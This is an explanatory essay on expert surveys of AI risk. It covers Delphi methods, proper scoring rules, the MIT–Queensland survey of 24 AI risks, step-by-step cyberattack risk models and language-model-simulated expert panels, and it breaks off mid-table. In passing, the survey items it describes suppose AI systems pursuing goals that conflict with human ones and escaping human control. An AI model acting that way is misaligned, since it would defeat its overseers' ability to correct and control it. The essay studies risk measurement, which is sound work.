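# Expert surveys of AI risk severity and the weight of anonymous expert judgements

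## What is expert elicitation, and why is it used for AI risk?

Expert elicitation is a planned way to gather judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge when data are lacking. Scientists and regulators have long used it for earthquakes, nuclear waste and climate change. Researchers now ask panels of experts how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) could do, who would suffer it and who ought to prevent it, and they usually publish the answers without attributing them to individuals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, run by researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland (the "MIT–Queensland study").

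Expert elicitation is needed because governments and companies must make decisions about AI before some of its harms have happened often enough to count, or at all. An insurer pricing a car policy can look up past accidents, but a health ministry deciding how much to spend against an AI-assisted engineered virus has no comparable record. Yet ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, as Saeri and colleagues note. Where there is no frequency data, someone has to judge the likelihood. A ministry that declines to do so and spends nothing on the risk is still acting on an unstated estimate.

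That argument is much stronger for some AI risks than for others. Deepfake fraud, privacy violations and discriminatory outputs already harm people daily, so researchers can count incidents, although the records are patchy. There are no past cases to extrapolate from for an AI system that escapes human control and causes mass deaths. Experts who rate fraud are therefore partly summarising evidence that a reader could check, while those who rate loss of control are mostly reporting the conclusion of an argument.

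Elicitation cannot create knowledge that the experts lack. If nobody on the panel can predict the matter better than chance, even a careful procedure produces only an average of guesses. But elicitation can make the experts' judgement open to inspection, because readers who see the reasons behind a number have something to dispute. Meyer and Booker, two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory who wrote a guide to the subject for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, count both the experts' answers and the thinking that led to them as expert judgement. They restrict the term to data that researchers obtain "in a deliberate, structured manner".

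### Four ways of asking

The simplest design is a one-off opinion survey, in which each respondent fills in a questionnaire alone and the researchers report the spread of answers. These surveys are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but any misreadings stay in the data. If half the respondents take "AI system" to mean a chatbot and the other half take it to mean an autonomous weapon, the results will show an apparent disagreement about danger that comes from their different readings of the term.

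A Delphi study runs in several rounds. The people consulted as experts, called panellists, give ratings and usually a written reason for each. The organisers then show every panellist the group's answers and reasons without names, and panellists may revise their own answers. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) names three features: panellists don't learn who holds which opinion, the organisers control the feedback between rounds, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's view. Saeri and colleagues chose the method for AI because data on many of the risks are scarce and the field changes fast. They expected the rounds to resolve disagreements that came only from misunderstood definitions, and anonymity to reduce the influence of status and conformity.

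In a risk-model workshop, the organisers break a question, such as how bad AI-assisted cybercrime will be, into a chain of steps and ask experts for a number at each. Suppose (the figures are invented) that experts expect 50 serious attempts on hospitals a year, a 4% chance that each succeeds, and $30 million of damage per success. The model then gives 50 × 0.04 × $30 million, or $60 million of damage a year. A security specialist can object to the 4% without having an opinion on hospital finances. However, the model can omit a route to harm, and errors multiply. If each of the three factors is double its true value, the product is eight times too high.

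In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to precisely worded questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. The scoring is essential because it gives participants a reason to think hard and leaves a record of whose forecasts were accurate.

Real projects mix these designs. A tournament can let participants read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, as a Delphi study does, and a workshop can use Delphi rounds to settle each number in its model. Knowing a study's label is therefore less useful than knowing exactly what the panellists estimated, whether they saw other people's answers first, and whether anyone will check their estimates.

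### How Delphi began

The method came out of Cold War planning at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and give its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, the experts had to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time. A 20-kiloton bomb is roughly the size of those dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

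The seven respondents were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered a series of questionnaires, and the experimenters fed information back to them between rounds. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the last from 167 to 360. The highest estimate went from a hundred times the lowest to a little over twice the lowest. RAND kept the result secret for about ten years and released a shortened version in 1962.

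The range narrowed impressively, but that doesn't show the estimates became more accurate. The war never happened, so nobody knows whether the true figure lay between 167 and 360. The seven experts may have moved because they learned something from the feedback. For example, an economist who had ignored how hard it is to knock out a steel mill could correct for that. They may also have moved because people at the edge of a group tend to move their estimates towards the middle. Either explanation is consistent with the final range.

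Questions with known answers can separate the two explanations, and RAND later ran studies using such questions. Dalkey reported in 1968 that opinions usually converged from round to round, and that accuracy also improved where he could check the answers. This is evidence for the method, but it comes from questions with checkable answers, unlike the bombing question and most questions about AI catastrophe. Dalkey's *DELPHI* also treats some remaining spread among the final answers as normal.

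RAND also published the harshest early criticism. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged the method by the standards of social experimentation, including test design, sampling and the choice of experts, and concluded that conventional Delphi was "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated". He wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaires and keep it only as an informal aid to thinking. It is hard to judge between him and Dalkey partly because "Delphi" has never meant one fixed procedure. Its inventors kept changing the design during its first two decades, and later users have changed it further, so a good result for one version is weak support for another.

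### Forecasts that can be graded

A formal forecast gives the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a set date, so that people who disagree now can agree later on whether it happened. It should state a threshold for what counts as the event and preferably name a source for checking the outcome. "AI will probably cause a disaster soon" is not a formal forecast because it doesn't specify a probability, a threshold or a deadline.

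A scoring rule is a formula that grades such a probability against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability stated and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Now let one forecaster give an event a 20% chance and another give it 2%:

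| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

If the event doesn't happen, the 2% forecaster scores better than the 20% forecaster, but only by about 0.04. If it does happen, she scores worse by 0.32. Over many questions on which the two give these same forecasts, their average scores are equal when 11% of the events happen. If more of them happen, the 20% forecaster scores better.

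The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster really believes the chance is q but announces p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Someone who believes 20% but says 2%, to sound level-headed, adds 0.18², or about 0.03, to her expected score. An opinion survey has no such penalty for respondents who adjust their answers to sound prudent or to draw attention to a cause.

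Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance and about twenty of them happen, she is well calibrated at 20%. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster skilled. If a tenth of the events on a list will happen, a person who answers 10% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09, but the answers don't show which events are more likely. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

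Superforecasters are people whom researchers have selected because their earlier scored forecasts were unusually accurate. The term comes from forecasting tournaments on world affairs that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues entered in the early 2010s. Selection doesn't depend on profession, so a superforecaster may know very little about machine learning.

Judging forecasters' accuracy takes many questions, because a single outcome is very weak evidence of which forecaster was more accurate. If the true probability of an event is 20%, the event still fails to happen four times in five, and each time a forecaster who said 2% scores better than one who said 20%. A forecast of catastrophe by 2030 can be checked against only one outcome.

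A formal forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a set date, unlike many other statements experts make in surveys. An example is "There is a 10% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $100 billion of damage by the end of 2030." The outcome won't by itself prove 10% right or wrong, but it will add a score to the forecaster's record. "AI-enabled cyberattacks are a severe risk" has no date or threshold. Ten years without such an attack would not refute it, because the speaker could have meant that these attacks are terrible but rare. To make it testable, someone would have to specify what counts as severe, how likely it is and by when. "AI developers are responsible for preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks" combines a claim about what developers can do, which evidence could undermine, with a claim about what they owe to others, which people can contest by argument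 but no event could falsify.

Expert surveys on AI contain all three sorts of statement, sometimes on the same page. Some of their figures fall between these sorts because they include a number and a deadline, but the event is too loosely defined for anyone to judge whether it happened. Saeri and colleagues say their own probabilities summarise expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

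### Who uses expert judgement on AI

Official bodies use AI experts in more than one way. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses them mainly as authors and reviewers. They assess the published evidence and write what they think it supports, and government-nominated advisers comment on the drafts. The experts use judgement to select and weigh studies, which differs from averaging a panel's answers. Readers can trace a sentence in the review to the study behind it, whereas they can trace a panel's mean of 10% only to the panellists' own judgements and any reasons they wrote down.

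The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly mentions panels. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) dates the final version to 10 July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such companies.

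Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* promise to gather information about each systemic risk beyond what tests of their own model reveal. The Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the English text lists "expert interviews and/or panels" among eight example methods, along with literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts of general trends and surveys of lay people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also mentions interviews with experts and laypeople in its summary of the process. Companies can therefore use expert panels but don't have to, and that passage sets no standard for choosing the experts or combining their answers. A separate passage lets companies use "aggregate forecasts, surveys" and estimates made with other companies to predict how soon their models will reach a more dangerous tier.

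Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The code accepts estimates in the form of a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate" or "critical", although such words can't be scored for accuracy. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that allows for the weaknesses of its assessment, and one of the code's examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can know that accuracy only if somebody asked earlier panels questions with checkable answers and then graded their responses.

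## How is a survey of AI risk severity carried out?

Before anyone can rate AI risks, someone has to decide what counts as a single risk. Saeri and colleagues took their list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories under seven headings. The categories range from fairly concrete ones, such as fraud and scams or loss of privacy, to diffuse ones, such as governance failure or the loss of human agency.

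Two categories that matter a lot for the results are easy to confuse. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, such as by writing malware or designing a bioweapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what an AI system can do, whether through misuse, accident, or the system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so two panellists could fear the same event and enter it under different categories.

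Six experts from AI research, policy and industry tested the draft survey by completing it while thinking aloud. They objected to its $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, which some estimates of current yearly damage already exceed. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a severity level. Based on the pilot, they also kept a five-year horizon and decided not to make anyone rank all 24 risks, since the testers found ranking beyond the top few artificial.

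### The severity ballot

For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

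The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose meaning nobody knew. The drawback is that one panellist may have pictured voluntary testing by companies and another a strict licensing law.

Written descriptions defined each level in ten areas of harm. Three of the ten, in shortened form, are:

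| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
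| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Suppose (the ballot is invented) that a panellist gives a risk 5 points for negligible harm, 15 for minor, 35 for substantial, 30 for severe and 15 for catastrophic. The expected severity is the average level, weighted by the points:

1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.35

The chance of catastrophe is simply the last entry, 15%. The researchers then average each figure over everyone who rated that risk.

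A second panellist might put 70 points on substantial harm, 25 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. Her expected severity would also be 3.35, but she would consider catastrophe only a third as likely as the first panellist does. For readers who care mainly about the worst outcomes, the catastrophe column is therefore more useful than the severity score.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, plots each risk's expected severity on one axis and its likelihood of significant harm on the other. Both values come from the same 100 points, because the panellists answered no separate question about likelihood. Readers can therefore mistake a position in the top right corner for bad scores on two separate tests.

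### Three rounds

Panellists answered on Qualtrics, an online survey platform. They gave their first ratings in September 2025, with optional reasons, and could revise them in October and again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. The later questionnaires came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave ratings unchanged. An unchanged rating could therefore reflect conviction or just a lack of time to reconsider.

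The 272 panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know, so each severity figure comes from only part of the panel, and for some risks that part is quite small. For example, 34 people rated environmental harm, while 163 rated lack of transparency, meaning the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions. Across the 24 risks, panellists made about 2,300 claims of expertise, or more than eight per person.

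Between rounds, the researchers sent the panellists histograms of the ratings, the written comments without names, and a summary of those comments. The study's supplement includes one such page, on AI systems pursuing their own goals in conflict with human ones, with a summary written by a language model. The summary starts with the panellists who expect substantial to severe harm, one of whom thinks models could complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own by 2030. Those who doubt that AI has goals at all appear near the end, though the first of the twelve comments below the summary is from one of them.

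Using a language model to summarise the panel's comments is a real weakness, even though Saeri and colleagues say they checked all AI-assisted content. An expert with eight risks to review may well read the summary and skip the comments, in which case the model's emphasis replaces the other experts' own words. One example can't show whether the summaries were generally more alarming than the comments. The researchers could have tested for this by giving half the panel only the comments.

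The researchers set no consensus threshold for the severity ballots because they wanted to keep each panellist's uncertainty visible, and they report averages instead. After three rounds, the panellists still differed sharply over how many points to assign to catastrophe.

### What the panel answered

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual. The last column shows how many panellists claimed expertise in each.

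| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

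"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the actual answers and records how far the average moves. A wide interval means that a slightly different set of similar people could have produced a different figure, but the interval doesn't measure whether those people are right.

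The order of the five is almost meaningless, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information still overlap slightly.

The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe under business as usual was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. MIT's public results page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a heading that these 18 "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" and attributes the figure to experts only in the sentence below. The team is more careful in interviews. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes co-author Peter Slattery: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

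With pragmatic mitigations, expected severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons & cyberattacks and environmental harm at 12%, and inequality & unemployment and power centralization at 11%. Competitive dynamics, one of the five risks in the table, fell by about ten percentage points to 7%, and environmental harm took its place, based on judgements from at most 34 people.

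Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't separate three explanations for a large drop. Panellists may think mitigations work well on that risk, they may think some are already under way, or the risk may have started high and had further to fall. The results therefore don't show that the panel thinks races are easier to fix than data centres' energy use. Slattery also tells Burnham that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If so, panellists probably counted some of the same harm under competition and again under weapons or dangerous capabilities.

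No risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations. This includes exposure to toxic content, for which one panellist called catastrophe within five years "unlikely" but still saw "a small tail risk".

In a separate question, all 272 panellists saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them. They chose weapons & cyberattacks most often (26.8% of the panel), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation & influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

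Competitive dynamics and false information are both in the top five for severity but not in the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranks eighth among concerns but twentieth by severity. Some of the difference arises because people could choose risks they had never rated for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may be more salient, or that people worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The question also asked about "causing harm" in general, so people could reasonably choose a moderate but widespread harm. I would not treat either ranking as a correction of the other.

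### Estimating a pathway step by step

A panellist who gives weapons & cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe combines every step towards the harm into one number. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, builds risk models instead.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attempt. To estimate the chance of success, the paper splits each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. For example, an attacker might have to get into a network, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and encrypt the data. The model counts an attempt as successful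 only if every stage succeeds.

Splitting the attack into stages shows how modest help at each stage can produce a larger gain overall. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an attack has five stages and a hacker has an 80% chance of completing each. The whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from past incidents, and had a specialist review the values. To estimate what AI adds, they used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. One of them, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles and measures the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts imagined an attacker with an AI that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty, then estimated the attacker's chance of succeeding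 at a given stage against a given target. They gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two.

Nine cybersecurity experts did this in two rounds for a single scenario, ransomware against a small business. Unlike the MIT–Queensland panellists, they discussed their differences between rounds, led by superforecasters. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's later account of the work, the scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. The team used language models to simulate experts for the other scenarios.

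A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a value for each factor from an expert's stated range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Pooling the runs for all the experts gave a range of possible yearly damage.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the imagined AI became more capable. In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

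The models are more useful for finding bottlenecks. In the ransomware scenario, gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, but moving between machines was the bigger obstacle for attackers with late-2025 AI. If this finding holds up, it can help a company decide which defence to buy, which a severity of 3.49 can't do.

The approach also works for risks other than hacking. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert elicitation and rates from comparable past events to convert AI capability test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk.

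People disagree about whether the decomposition improves the final estimate. In the comments on SaferAI's account, one reader argued that experts would do better if researchers asked them directly for the total damage. An expert answering that broad question can allow for more criminals taking up a profitable attack and for victims improving their defences, whereas SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant. The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different scenario.

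The reader reasonably answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they disagree about the model, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model themselves. SaferAI's evidence for splitting the total into narrow questions comes from studies published between 1988 and 1996, which the team concedes may not apply to its kind of model. It wants to compare experts' direct estimates of the total with those built from narrow questions, but hasn't yet had the time to do so or the money to pay the experts. It also hasn't checked the models against real incidents.

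Still, a model made of separate parts is easier to correct. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, anticipates tests that would measure individual steps directly and so reduce the need for expert guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a statistical method in which analysts treat the expert's probability as a starting belief and update it as data arrive. SaferAI points to nuclear power as a precedent. The first big probabilistic study of reactor accidents, in 1975, drew such heavy criticism that the US regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such events.

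### Panels simulated by language models

A human panel costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks per scenario, so panels can't estimate hundreds of numbers or start again whenever a new AI model comes out. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the panellists. They gave one model five roles, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated panellists then went through Delphi rounds, and a model acting as mediator summarised their answers.

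Nobody can observe the true value of most risk estimates, so Lorenz and Fritz began with a task that has known answers. They took published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a simulated panel, in a single round, to predict it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

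When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. Most of the skill returned once the panel knew which AI systems it was judging. This shows that the simulated panels use relevant information, which they must do to be trusted. But predicting one test score from a table of similar scores is much easier than predicting how many criminal gangs will take up ransomware. The simulated panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

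Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. The first was *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, in which two human panels estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. This agreement with one human panel is less impressive because the other human panel gave quite different answers.

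In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the simulated panels gave estimates close to the humans' for probabilities but not for counts. In the scenarios with more capable AI, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans of how many attackers and attempts AI would add. The language models that Murray and colleagues themselves used often gave lower estimates than the humans for such quantities. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the set-up, so an analyst can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

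The third study, from 2019, asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels' medians were around 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human panel. For 2300, the two language models differed by a factor of 2.6. The simulated panels were weakest on the questions where the human experts were least certain, which are the questions researchers most want help with.

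Five roles played by one model also can't be counted as five separate experts. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. A reader who took the narrow final spread between roles as a sign of confidence would be misled. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between models instead.

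Simulated panels may be most valuable for testing the questions before humans see them. In the ransomware study, the briefing sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but most simulated panellists started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. The mistake was visible in their written reasoning, and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The MIT–Queensland team relied on six people thinking aloud to catch such problems. A simulated panel could have gone through all 24 risks and both scenarios beforehand at little cost.

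## What do the severity figures mean, and what can distort them?

When panellists rated dangerous capabilities, they put an average of 21.5 of their 100 points on catastrophe under business as usual and 12 under pragmatic mitigations. If a reader thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, the panel's forecast comes to about 17%, not the 21.5% reported in headlines.

### What counts as a catastrophe

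The worst severity level covers ten areas of harm, and meeting the description for any one of them seems to be enough. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in losses, a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. But panellists had a single set of points for all ten areas, so someone who fears an engineered pandemic and someone who fears a run of costly cyberattacks would put their points on the same level, and the figures don't distinguish between the two fears. Saeri and colleagues warn that panellists may have concentrated on one area, perhaps financial losses because they are easy to count. At least one panellist did concentrate on one area when rating disinformation, using the descriptions for democratic norms because they seemed the most relevant.

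The ten harms described as catastrophic are not equally bad. Treating a $100 billion loss and a million deaths as equally severe values each death at $100,000. US government agencies typically use a value of $10 million or more per death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the number on the scale. The mismatch is smaller for severe harm, which starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, implying $1 million per death. Saeri and colleagues think the scale errs in the other direction for democracy, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

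A risk can therefore reach the top level much more easily through financial losses than through deaths. A panellist rating inequality and unemployment pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the scale would make that a catastrophe, even in a future that was going well overall. The ballots don't show whether few or most of the 21.5 points referred to mass death, which is what a reader may picture on seeing the word "catastrophe".

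### One disaster or five years of losses

The scale doesn't specify whether a loss means the damage from one event, one year or the whole period up to 2030. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with pragmatic mitigations. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which is the threshold for catastrophe. Read as a yearly figure, $20 billion falls between severe harm, which ends at $10 billion, and catastrophe. The researchers left this gap when they raised the top threshold.

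Another panellist asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Rounding up would raise the estimated chance of catastrophe, and rounding down would lower it. Saeri and colleagues don't report how panellists dealt with this gap between levels.

Comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information give $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, so at least one panellist had divided the $100 billion by five. (The comments are anonymous and could all come from one person.) Those on fraud and cyberattacks add that AI-assisted crime already costs more than this. On that reading, present losses only have to continue to count as a catastrophe, and the probability should be close to 100%. A panellist who took the same words to mean a single $100 billion attack might reasonably answer 5%. The average of the two answers would be around 50%, which doesn't represent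 either panellist's view.

One more sentence in the instructions, telling panellists whether to add up losses over the five years, would have prevented this problem. Delphi rounds are supposed to catch such misunderstandings, and the panellists' comments did reveal this one, but to fix it the researchers would have had to change the scale midway and make everyone start again.

### Harm compared with what?

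Some of the harm the survey asked about would happen without AI. Vasco Grilo raised this on 17 June 2026 in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the forum post that announced the study. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI may not have increased the risks, but only become associated with all of them because people are building it into practically everything.

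Panellists can reasonably interpret the question "How likely is a catastrophe from AI-enabled cyberattacks?" differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030 is 20%, and would be 15% if AI didn't exist. Nearly every attacker will use AI for something by 2030, so a panellist who counts any attack that involves AI will answer almost 20%. One who counts only the risk AI adds will answer 5%.

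During the study, one panellist asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI. The panellist's example was a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimated it in certain groups, so fewer of those patients received transplants and more died waiting. If the alternative was an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, it isn't obvious how many of the deaths to blame on the formula. The panellist also noted that some companies would profit from unequal performance, and asked whether their gains should offset the losses of others.

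In their written comments, panellists used different baselines. One, on the loss of a shared reality, cited the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over Covid, most of which would have occurred without AI. Another, on dangerous capabilities, tried to count only the additional casualties caused by AI-enhanced drones in the same war, and put them between 1,000 and 100,000.

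Grilo's objection is strongest for fraud, inequality and environmental harm, which all existed long before AI. It doesn't apply to misalignment, which can't happen without AI systems. It partly applies to dangerous capabilities, because people could already build weapons and spread lies without AI. Researchers could easily measure the effect by asking half of a panel about catastrophes from AI and the other half about the same catastrophes from any cause. If the two halves gave similar answers, Grilo's suspicion would be largely right.

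### What the intervals measure

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% figure. The interval reflects only how much the figure could vary depending on who was on the panel, not the range that probably contains the true chance of catastrophe. With 12,000 similar people instead of 120 and the same spread of answers, it would shrink to roughly 21% to 22%, although nobody would know any more about AI. It also leaves out every error that panellists share. If they all misread the loss threshold in the same way, their answers would agree more closely and the interval would narrow.

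The width of the interval reflects how much the panel disagreed. With 120 answers, an interval this wide means the individual answers must have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of about 27 percentage points. Since nobody can answer less than zero, some panellists must have given catastrophe more than half of their points, while many others probably gave it very few. The average of 21.5% may therefore be hardly anyone's own opinion.

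Nor can readers add up the figures for different risks. The 18 risks at 10% or more already sum to at least 180%. A more careful reader might treat them as independent and calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe as

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

but this is wrong too, because the categories overlap and panellists could count the same deaths under several of them. If all 18 percentages referred to one and the same event, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than the largest of them.

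Saeri and colleagues say they didn't assess this joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also warns against combining the figures. Different subsets of the panel rated each risk, so even a good model of the overlaps would combine different people's opinions. One extra question about the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have been more useful than any such calculation.

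### The pull of five boxes

Panellists had to spread their points over five boxes, and the number of boxes may have influenced their answers. In 2005, the psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen described how people making such judgements tend to start from an equal share for every box and adjust too little towards what they believe. If a researcher splits one box in two, the two halves together receive more probability than the single box did, even though they cover the same outcomes.

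With five boxes, the equal share is 20%. If a panellist gives this default a weight of w, then

reported chance = (1 − w) × belief + w × 20%

Someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 2%, but gives 40% weight to the default of 20%, reports 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. That is more than four times their real belief, and they may not realize it.

Nobody knows whether this happened in the MIT–Queensland study, because the researchers didn't test for it. The published results do limit how strong the pull can have been. If every panellist had given the default a weight of 40%, no risk could have averaged less than 8%, yet competitive dynamics averaged 7% with mitigations. A weight of 25% is harder to exclude. It would make a panel that thought catastrophe impossible report 5%, the level that all 24 risks exceeded even with mitigations. The table shows what beliefs would lie behind some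 of the reported figures if the weight were 25% throughout:

| Risk and scenario | Reported chance of catastrophe | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|
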